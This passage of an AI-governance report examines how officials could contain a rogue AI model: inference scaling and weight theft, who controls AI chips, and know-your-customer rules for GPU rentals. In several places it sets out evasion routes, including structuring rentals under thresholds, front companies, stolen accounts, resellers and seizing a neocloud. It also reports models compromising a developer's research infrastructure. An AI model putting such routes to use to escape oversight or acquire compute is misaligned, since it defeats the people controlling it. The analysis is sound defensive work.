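A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

What follows depends on where the extra inference takes place. Suppose it takes place at deployment, each time someone uses the model. If every task needs 100 times as much, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks, and the illustrative fleet of 100,000 copies does the work of 1,000. Ord's formula for a model's lifetime compute shows what this means for a thief:

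C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of times anyone uses the model, and I the number of tokens it writes each time. Someone who steals the weights avoids the compute in the first two terms but still needs the compute in the third. If the third term is most of the total, which Ord believes is usual for commercial models, stealing the weights or downloading public ones saves little compute. Limits on chips would have more effect, because they would reduce what the model can do as well as how many copies can do it.

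A developer could also use the extra inference during training. It would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It reached an estimated rating of 5,185, far above any human, when it searched through possible moves, and 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it didn't. A language model improved like this would carry much of the benefit in its weights and would need little compute to run. That would reverse the conclusion for containment, because the weights would be more valuable to steal and limiting chips would do less to contain the model. Ord thought it was unclear whether the method would work for language models.

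*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025) is more cautious than the February essay. Ord argues that inference at deployment only "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights, and that it complicates training-compute thresholds, whereas the February essay claimed it would break them. Ord adds that regulators need not abandon the thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. More companies can supply inference than can host a giant training run, so Ord expects that customer checks, data center monitoring and export controls are likely to become less effective, and that chips would matter more but be harder to police.

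Ord also makes an exception for a thief who wants high performance on a few tasks. A rogue model may well be in the same position, since it might need to find one serious software flaw and could use little inference on everything else. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, 100,000 times as much inference is 100 million tokens. Two servers running 60 copies at 20 tokens a second each would generate that many in about a day. Extra inference eventually stops helping, and 60 copies working in parallel are not as good as one long chain of reasoning. Even so, limiting the model to two servers would reduce the number of hard problems it could attempt much more than their difficulty.

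Ord's best evidence in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* is a comparison of two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained to reason using reinforcement learning, and Ord assumes that it started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better answers at the same length accounted for 6 of those points, and reasoning up to 30 times as long accounted for the other 28. The share due to longer reasoning was 82% on this test, and 63% and 92% on two others. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and the newer one dates from early 2025.

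Newer evidence weakens the claim that pre-training had stalled. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text before any post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) interprets the same data as support for the title claim of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If that claim is right, new weights contain more capability than Ord's scenario allows, which makes them more valuable to a thief.

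Post-training also continues to produce gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with equally good pre-training still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Ord's argument therefore probably describes part of current progress, and a regulator should not count on expensive inference to make stolen weights harmless.

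Small models are also becoming more capable, which weakens any limit on chips. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given average benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model with the illustrative model's abilities would need two 80 GB chips after a year, down from sixteen now. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five to ten times a year, which would offset a hundredfold rise in inference per task within two or three years. Benchmarks probably overstate what these models can do. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, and *How far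 behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The rogue model's own weights also still fill 1 TB until it or a helper compresses them or distills them into a smaller successor, which might not share its goals.

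## Where inference capacity is and who controls it

A regulator who wants to limit how many chips an unidentified user can get has to work through whoever can cut that user off. That is usually the owner of the chips, but it may also be a tenant renting the whole building or the landlord who supplies the building's electricity.

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of who owns AI chips. It counts the chips sold since 2022 and converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20.2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. Chinese customers held another 1.12 million, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* to examine how governments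 could enforce an international AI agreement.

Some of these chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. It also projects that the stock will roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025. The shares below are therefore a better guide than the totals, though they are also a year old.

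The table groups inference capacity by the kind of site an official would have to contact. The first two rows overlap because the leading developers rent most of their chips.

| Site | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 | Operators | Usual term | What the operator can see and stop | Matters most when the weights are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own clusters | Five developers used about 38% of running chips | 5 large ones | Owned, or rented for years | Every job, in principle; can stop any of them | Still with the developer |
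| Hyperscale clouds | 71% | 5, of which 4 rent to outsiders | Hours to five years | How hard the chips are working, but usually not which model; can stop any customer | Still with the developer, as its landlord |
| Specialist GPU clouds | CoreWeave 4%, the others perhaps 8% to 15% | About 300 | One month to five years | As above, with fewer staff | Copied to outside machines |
| Marketplaces and pooled networks | Unknown, probably under 2% | No reliable count | Hours or days | Accounts and payments; some networks have nobody in charge | Copied to outside machines |
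| Company-owned servers | Unknown, a few percent | No reliable count | None | Everything, if someone looks; can unplug the machine | Public |
| Consumer graphics cards | Outside the count | Millions of owners | None | Owners can switch off but may not notice anything | Public |

### Developers and the clouds they rent from

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 600,000. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Of the five, only xAI owned most of its chips directly. OpenAI mainly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

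A rogue copy inside a developer's research cluster is therefore quite likely to be running on another company's machine. The official should call the developer first, because its staff know what each job should be doing. The cloud company is the fallback, because it can disconnect the machines even if the model has obtained the developer's own credentials. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure in July.

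Even the developer's staff may struggle to notice an extra copy of a model. Discussing the Hugging Face incident on ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe said that OpenAI was training a model on long tasks, and that this kind of training runs thousands of copies in parallel.

Data centers also change tenants. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI built for itself. An official using last year's list would reach xAI, which can cut the power, but not Anthropic, which knows what is running. Anthropic also committed about $45 billion to the cloud company Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026).

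Developers also do not control every authorized copy of their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute over which OpenAI has no operational control. Epoch AI guesses that this adds around 25% to the compute used for OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI has not received a share of Microsoft's revenue from these customers since a renegotiation in April 2026. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, stopping all the authorized copies would require contacting the cloud providers as well as the developer.

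Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Meta has no cloud business. The other four rent out chips but also use many for their own models and for products such as search and advertising.

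Each of these companies runs many data centers, and an order to one company can reach all its sites if the company has a way to pass it on. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half* reports that the three largest cloud companies hold 58% of all hyperscale data center capacity, including capacity not used for AI.

*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the readings a good cloud provider should offer its customers: how busy each chip is, its temperature and power draw, memory errors, and traffic between machines. These readings show that a customer is working the chips hard, which is true of most customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed software that would let a cloud provider check whether its customers were following the rules as something for researchers to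 build.

### The rental market

SemiAnalysis tracked 124 GPU cloud providers in October 2024 and 209 in November 2025. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) puts the number at 323 by September 2026. That count includes the hyperscale clouds, but most of the newcomers are neoclouds, companies that do little besides rent out GPUs. The survey examined 77 providers and gave a medal to only 19.

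CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 852,000 H100-equivalents, and CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 own fewer than 57,000 each on average. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips it cannot attribute to an owner, but it has no breakdown.

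A customer with no track record would currently find it hard to rent a large cluster from a neocloud. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that five years is the most common term for the large contracts that lenders will finance. They knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, sometimes with full payment due in advance. These terms are a problem for companies that run models for others, which refuse to commit for more than a year. They would be just as much of a problem for a rogue model renting through a front company with no credit history.

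Nvidia is trying to change this. It has begun to guarantee neoclouds a minimum income by promising to rent their chips itself if nobody else does, so that they can afford to offer contracts of under a year. Startups badly need shorter contracts, but such contracts would also make it easier for an unknown customer to get a few hundred chips quickly, so the protection that scarcity now provides may not last.

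Neoclouds often do not own the buildings that house their chips. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes an arrangement in which a landlord owns the power supply, the neocloud holds the lease and the customer guarantees the rent. Some neoclouds rent chips to Microsoft, which rents them out to its own customers. An official might have to go through three companies to find out who is using a server, but the landlord can turn off its electricity without knowing who the user is.

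Contact details will go out of date quickly. Gibson reports that neoclouds are spending far more cash than they bring in, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raises the question of how many of them the market can support. When one fails, its chips will probably keep running under a new owner.

Security is the bigger worry, because a model in control of a neocloud's own systems would not need to pay for compute or pass the company's customer checks. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 went that far, but some small providers are poorly prepared for such an attack. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported in 2025 that the lowest-rated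 providers lacked even basic security certification.

Marketplaces and brokers rent out machines that belong to other people, often one at a time. They can close an account, but only the owner can inspect the machine. Pooled networks such as Akash, io.net and Theta work similarly and pay owners in cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) collects their advertised savings, which range from 50% to 85% compared with ordinary clouds. It lists their main drawback as slow connections between machines in different places, which communicate over the public internet. Slow connections hinder inference much less than training.

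The best evidence of how much hardware such networks can gather comes from a cryptocurrency called Pearl. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that its miners were running the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and drawing 112 megawatts. At 350 watts each, half the rating of an H100, these were probably much weaker chips, so the whole network came to less than 1.6% of the world's AI compute. None of the 8,012 mining machines in the sample did any inference, but they show how much hardware people will supply for money without asking what it is for. Cheap GPUs on the marketplace Vast.ai had cost $0.15 an hour for six months, and the price rose 90% within two weeks of the release of one mining program. The study does not attribute the whole rise to Pearl, but officials could easily watch for sudden jumps in marketplace prices.

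A network may also have no operator to contact. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which a protocol assigns inference jobs to idle home graphics cards, checks a sample of the results and holds back some of the owners' earnings as a deposit against cheating. Its first jobs would use models small enough to fit on one card, so at first it could not run the illustrative 1 TB model. It might run a smaller successor distilled from that model.

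### Machines outside the rental market

Many companies, universities and governments run their own AI servers. Tesla, one of the few to publish a figure, had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 large systems and found that companies' share of total performance had grown from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, with the public sector below 20%. The data cover only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI attributes all but about 17% of capacity to the companies it names and to Chinese customers. That 17% includes neoclouds, so governments and universities must have held well under 20% by the end of 2025.

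An owner that runs its own servers can see everything on them and shut them down without anyone's permission. But some owners may not be monitoring their servers. A business that bought eight GPUs for an internal chatbot, for example, may have no security staff. If the rogue model's weights are public, the business may also be running the same model on purpose.

The count leaves out older chips and consumer graphics cards. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes serving a 70-billion-parameter model on second-hand GPUs that cost about $60 each. *Lattice* (2026), a blockchain white paper, roughly estimates that 10 million to 20 million consumer cards worldwide are suitable for mining. If the average card had a tenth of an H100's speed, they would add the equivalent of 1 million to 2 million H100s, or 5% to 10% of the total.

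Home machines are difficult to use together. The illustrative model would need more than 40 cards with 24 GB of memory each, and data would have to pass between them for every token. Petals, a volunteer project, did split a model with 176 billion parameters across home machines, but it had only a little over 800 active contributors at its peak, according to *SwarmHarness* (2026). A rogue model would do better to look for one neglected server.

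### How many operators must cooperate

Epoch AI estimates that Google has 5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Subtracting these from the total for the five hyperscale companies leaves roughly 3.5 million for Microsoft.

1. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold 54%, so three companies are enough for half.
2. Adding Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI brings the total to 78%. The official then needs about 420,000 more chips to reach 80%. Tesla and six average members of the 15 neoclouds after CoreWeave would supply them, making 14 operators. It would take fewer if some of those neoclouds are well above average.
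3. At 95% the official can afford to miss only about 1 million chips. Suppose that Tesla, all 15 neoclouds and every Chinese owner cooperate. That leaves 1.36 million chips to find among smaller owners. If each of these had 57,000, it would take 24 of them, for a total of 47 operators besides the Chinese ones. If 300 owners hold equal shares of what is left, it would take 170, for a total of about 190.

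The 84 providers that SemiAnalysis rated in 2025 covered 95% of the rental market by volume, which offers a rough check on the last step. Reaching 95% requires Chinese participation, because all other owners together hold only 94.5%. Their share falls to between 87% and 93% if Epoch AI is right that smugglers took 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China.

Suppose the rogue model gets 1% of the chips that the cooperating operators do not cover. Each pair of servers has 16 chips and can run about 60 copies of the model on long tasks.

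| Capacity covered | Operators needed | Chips in 1% of the rest | Server pairs | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 101,000 | 6,300 | 380,000 |
| 80% | About 14 | 40,400 | 2,500 | 150,000 |
| 95% | About 50 to 190, plus Chinese owners | 10,100 | 630 | 38,000 |

The last row is discouraging. By the earlier estimate, the illustrative model would need between 140 and 4,600 chips to write as many tokens as 10,000 people, and 1% of the uncovered 5% of capacity is more than twice the upper figure. The official would have to cover 97.7% of capacity to reduce that amount to 4,600 chips, and 99.93% to reduce it to 140, which no list of operators will achieve. If the world's stock of chips has tripled since, the figures for chips, pairs and copies have tripled too.

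One percent may be too high, though. An H100 cost about $2.65 an hour on a one-year rental in May 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's index, so 10,100 of them would cost around $640,000 a day. A model that had to pay would probably run short of money well before it ran out of suppliers outside the agreement. A model that broke in would not have to pay, but it would have to stay unnoticed on hundreds of servers that their owners wanted to use for other things. The result depends equally on the share of capacity outside the agreement and on how much of that share the model can get. Better security at small providers could therefore help as much as getting more of them to join the agreement.

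A rogue model might also build or take over a site that no one has listed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 630 server pairs would be right at that limit.

### What concentration is worth

The main reason to start with the three large cloud companies is speed, though they also offer more coverage for the effort than any other group of operators. All three can join one phone call, and they have security teams working around the clock. Most of their machines are probably within reach of the US government, since the United States had about 75% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data.

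The hyperscale clouds are also the most valuable targets for a rogue model. One percent of Google's chips is 50,000, nearly as many as each of the 15 neoclouds after CoreWeave could own on average. A model that could hide inside a hyperscale cloud might not need to go anywhere else. These clouds also have the largest number of innocent customers, including the developers whose products reach more than a billion people, so their managers will hesitate to stop any workload they have not identified. At a neocloud with one tenant, it's much easier to work out who a shutdown would hurt.

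Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that all such controls are futile, because most apply in only one country and do not affect models that people run on their own machines. The coverage calculation supports this for a small deployment but not for a large one, because very few suppliers can provide 100,000 chips and most of them are American companies.

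Total chips are not the best way to rank suppliers for this purpose, because a model that has money but cannot break in can use only chips that new customers can rent at short notice. This excludes Meta's 2.3 million chips and any neocloud cluster with a single tenant for five years. The available chips are probably a small part of the total, and many of them are offered by the marketplaces and smaller clouds that rank last by size. While the weights are still with the developer, two calls may be enough, one to the developer and one to its landlord. If the weights have just left the developer and only a few copies are running, the official should call the marketplaces and smaller clouds about new customers and, at the same time, the hyperscale clouds about intruders. Once the weights are public, calls to the largest owners can only limit the size of a deployment.

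## Identity checks and usage limits for rented GPUs

A model that has money but cannot break into anyone's servers has to become a customer. It needs an account, a way to pay and, for a large order, a contract, and a provider can check each of these and turn it away. Banks have done similar checks for decades, called "know your customer", or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require the same of companies that rent out AI chips.

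Egan and Heim wanted the government to see who was training the most advanced models, and to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. They left inference for later work. In one footnote, though, they imagined an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, and suggested providers should verify that every customer is a genuine legal entity.

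*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by giving compute providers four roles: securing the models and data on their machines, keeping records of who used what, verifying customers' claims about their identity and work, and enforcing the rules by withholding compute from anyone who breaks them. If someone found a rogue copy on a server, the records would help investigators trace who had rented the server. Verification and enforcement might keep the copy from getting onto the server at all.

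Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and concluded that the industry could already do much of this. Providers already keep billing records and routinely close accounts. They could probably check identities rigorously if they focused on large customers. But they can't block a particular model without looking at their customers' code or data. So an official can have an account cut off today, but must first know which account to cut off.

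### Whom to check

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The proposal covered even free trials if the customer could run software of its choice, according to the definition quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Heim and colleagues note criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyberattacks, while harming privacy and making US providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues would check only customers, foreign or American, who rent enough compute to develop or deploy frontier models.

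Size is the better test for finding a rogue model, because its account could be in anyone's name. But checking only the direct customers of large clouds would miss some users, since a reseller might rent a thousand chips in its own name and rent them out eight at a time. The 2024 proposal would have covered resellers, including foreign ones, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, and Egan and Heim would have providers investigate anyone a customer sublets to. I would put the main duty to check users on whichever company gives the end user control of the machine, since companies further up the chain never deal with that user. On a marketplace, the duty would fall on the marketplace itself, because the owner of a single server cannot realistically investigate tenants. The rule would not cover pooled networks that have no operator.

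The reach of a rule also depends on how it defines a cloud service. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill discussed below, distinguishes renting bare machines from using a managed platform, where the provider looks after more of the software. A rule limited to bare machines would miss a customer who does the same work on a platform. To guard against a rogue model, the rule should cover any service that lets customers upload and run their own model weights.

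Heim and colleagues would also count a company's use of its own chips, so that an AI developer could not avoid the rules by saying it has no customers. This helps oversee training but does very little about a rogue copy inside the developer's data center, because the copy doesn't open an account and uses credentials the provider already trusts.

### Setting the rental size

Egan and Heim would start the checks at roughly the total compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Providers can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours on its bill. Their proposal includes warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and a cutoff for any customer who reaches it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

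Like the customer checks in California's vetoed SB 1047, this would miss nearly everyone who only runs a finished model. Heim and colleagues calculate that 60,000 H100 chips running at 34% of their peak speed would take 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. The two servers that hold the illustrative 1-trillion-parameter model have 16 chips in total. At the same rate per chip, they would take about 920 years to reach the threshold, and a thousand chips would take about 15 years.

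Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total, to catch developers who train a model in stages at several providers. For inference the rate is the more useful of the two, but on its own it would catch a researcher who rents 64 chips for an afternoon. A rogue model needs to keep running, so a threshold can combine the number of chips with the time. The capacity estimates for the illustrative model suggest something like this:

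- Up to 16 chips for a week, or 2,688 chip-hours: the provider's ordinary payment and fraud checks.
- More than that: a verified identity, a known source of payment and an entry in a shared record of use.
- More than 128 chips for over a week: a full investigation of the owners, the purpose and any subtenants, followed by continued monitoring.

The last figure is just below 140 chips, the lowest estimate of how many it would take to produce as many tokens as 10,000 people. At the May 2026 price of $2.65 per chip per hour, 128 chips cost about $8,100 a day, or $3 million a year. Answering some questions is a small burden for customers who spend that much. The first tier does not restrict a deployment of two servers, which is too small for any inference control to prevent.

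### Tracing owners and payments

The checks that Egan and Heim propose for companies follow banking practice. A customer would supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of its directors. It would also name its beneficial owners, whom US financial rules define as people who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would collect these owners' birth dates, addresses and identity numbers, and check them against government registers. Honest companies should have all this ready, because their banks ask for it.

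Heim and colleagues point out that dishonest customers can falsify names, billing addresses and internet addresses, but can hardly alter the provider's own record of which machines they rented and for how long. For customers who might be hiding something, they suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply in risky cases, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's owners.

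Checking where a customer's money comes from may work better than collecting documents. Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of funding as a sign of high risk, and suggest that the customer might have to explain it or lose access. Someone acting for a rogue model can register a company fairly easily, but a plausible history of earnings is harder to produce. A provider could also require large customers to pay from a bank account in the company's own name, which would add the bank's checks to the provider's.

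Egan and Heim hoped that a US ownership disclosure rule, due to start in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. Governments can narrow or abandon such rules, so a provider would be safer collecting the information itself.

### Adding up accounts and providers

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by splitting larger sums between accounts or days, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. A rogue model could similarly split its GPU rentals to stay under a limit.

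Suppose the rogue model rents 4,600 chips, the highest estimate of the number needed to match the output of 10,000 people, and keeps every account just small enough to avoid a full check. Suppose each account also has a 2% chance of being discovered each month, independent of the others. The table compares three thresholds for a full check. The highest is roughly where the US export rule of November 2026 begins to apply.

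| Chips allowed per account | Accounts needed | Chance that at least one is discovered in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 759 | 7 | 13% |
| 128 | 36 | 52% |
| 16 | 288 | 99.7% |

The 2% is invented, but the pattern would be similar with other figures. Lower thresholds force the operator to maintain more identities, any of which could be discovered. If the accounts share an owner, a bank account or a device, investigators who find one may be able to close them all. Otherwise, the model loses only 16 chips and can keep using the rest.

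Providers probably already look for one person posing as several customers, because people do this to get around terms of service. Comparing customers across companies is harder. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing customer information. They are somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, but they think sharing information about compute customers might need official guidance or protection in statute.

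They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The companies would have to compare owners, payment accounts and devices as well as company names, or a customer could avoid a match by using a new name each time. The 323 GPU clouds on the market form about 52,000 pairs, so sending coded records to a single body would be more practical than making a separate agreement for each pair. Resellers would have to report each end user's total to the same body, since otherwise a customer's usage could be hidden in the reseller's total.

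### Reporting and suspending service

Heim and colleagues would leave most records with the provider. Regulators could receive anonymous totals, and the provider would report a named customer only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or if the law specifically required it. Egan and Heim list some grounds for a report, such as a request for much more compute than leading models usually need. A list aimed at rogue models should add accounts whose registered owner cannot be reached or knows nothing about the work. Egan and Heim would also have providers record refusals, which matters a good deal for a rogue model because an applicant rejected by one company can try another the same afternoon.

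Providers can suspend customers under their own terms of service, which is the most useful power for a fast response. Heim and Egan argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that rented compute is easier to govern than exported chips because the provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. Heim and colleagues suggest that, during an investigation, a provider could reduce a customer's compute or stop one suspicious job instead of cutting off all access.

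The US government has limited power to restrict access to rented GPUs. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on service to certain foreign customers and jurisdictions. But Heim and colleagues found that this power depended on a pattern of malicious cyber activity by foreigners, and that there was no equivalent for risks arising inside the United States. A US official worried about an American account would therefore have to rely mostly on the provider's voluntary cooperation. Heim and colleagues call for new legislation, clear rules on who may order what, and a process for appeals.

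### US law in December 2026

The January 2024 proposal came closest to a general US rule on identifying cloud customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year, but none had appeared by March 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on text from that month, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 also removed part of the basis for the proposal. Customer checks have had support from both parties. The Trump and Biden administrations each proposed them, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

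Congress has concentrated on export controls. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of controlled technology over a network if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It would not itself require any provider to identify anyone. The Senate's version, S. 3519, was still in committee when IAPS reviewed it. That version covers only rented infrastructure, and only users connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. In the House debate, Representative Baumgartner mentioned AI "systems that evade human oversight", but as something that foreign adversaries might train on American chips.

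The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to prevent customers from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

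BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule therefore applies to the chips instead of the service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

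Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is the export-control measure of a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That many chips would fill about 47 of the server pairs that run the illustrative model, enough for roughly 2,800 copies on long tasks, and would rent for about $48,000 a day.

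Several parts of the rule would be useful against a rogue model. The threshold measures hardware in use instead of accumulated computation, so it suits inference. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers count as one if a network lets them share work as a single system, which prevents an operator from staying under the threshold by splitting a customer's work across linked buildings. The rule also covers data centers that start serving these customers after receiving the chips, and data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license.

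The headquarters test makes the rule almost irrelevant to rogue models. A rogue model has no headquarters, and its account could be in the name of a small company in Ohio, a stolen identity in France or a university unaware of what is running. None of these would trigger the rule, however many chips they rented. If the account belonged to a Chinese company, the license requirement would still depend on what the chip supplier knew about the data center's customers, and the rule would not require anyone to ask what the customer was running. Because the rule counts compute by data center, a customer could also stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. To use this rule against rogue models, the Commerce Department would have to drop the headquarters test, lower the threshold and add up each customer's use across providers. It would probably also need new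 authority from Congress, since its present powers mostly concern foreigners.

### Whether a rogue model could pay for compute

People who discuss AI risk on online forums disagree about how hard it would be to stop a rogue system from paying for compute. If stopping these payments is easy, customer checks deserve a large share of the effort. Otherwise, the money might be better spent on securing servers.

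There are good reasons to think it is easy to keep a rogue model from renting GPUs. A model cannot sign a contract in its own name, so it needs a person or company to act for it, and that person can make mistakes or report it. Egan and Heim observe that large orders usually go through a sales team, which already has to check that the customer will pay. The five-year terms that many GPU clouds now want would exclude most newcomers. A model that rents its machines also has to keep passing checks for as long as it runs, whereas a money launderer can succeed with a single transfer.

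However, the model needs only one careless provider, and it can choose among hundreds in many countries. It can also pay people to act for it without telling them what they are working for. Criminals still move money through banks that spend enormous sums on stopping them. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this became known only when Reuters journalists examined procurement documents. The case shows how little monitoring there was, but it is weaker evidence that customers can defeat proper checks, because the law did not require any.

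I think whether identity checks and usage limits would stop a rogue model depends mostly on how much compute it tries to rent. They are unlikely to stop a model with some money from renting two servers. Renting thousands of chips would be harder if suppliers share information, because the model would need either a few very convincing customer accounts or many small ones. Between those extremes, the outcome is hard to predict and would depend on how good the model is at deceiving people and how many people are willing to help it.

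A rogue model could get GPUs from a provider through a person acting on its behalf, a stolen account or a reseller. Each route leaves different signs, and checking for them inconveniences a different group of honest customers.

| Route | What the provider sees | Signs to look for | Burden on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or company acting as a front | A real customer with valid documents | Unclear source of money; much more compute than the stated business needs; nobody who can explain the work | New companies also have short histories and grow suddenly |
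| A stolen account | A customer who has already passed the checks | New devices, locations or working hours; a sudden rise in use; an owner surprised by the bill | Delays when a customer travels, changes staff or expands |
| A reseller | One large and reputable customer | No list of end users; many unrelated jobs in one account | Resellers must show their customer lists to a supplier that may also be a competitor |

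A check at sign-up doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account, because the real owner passed it. Providers need to watch for later changes in how an account is used, and they have most of the necessary information in their records. Heim and colleagues list device identifiers, languages, time zones and access times among the data that providers commonly collect. When an account's use jumps, the provider can call the owner on a number it already has, which costs very little.

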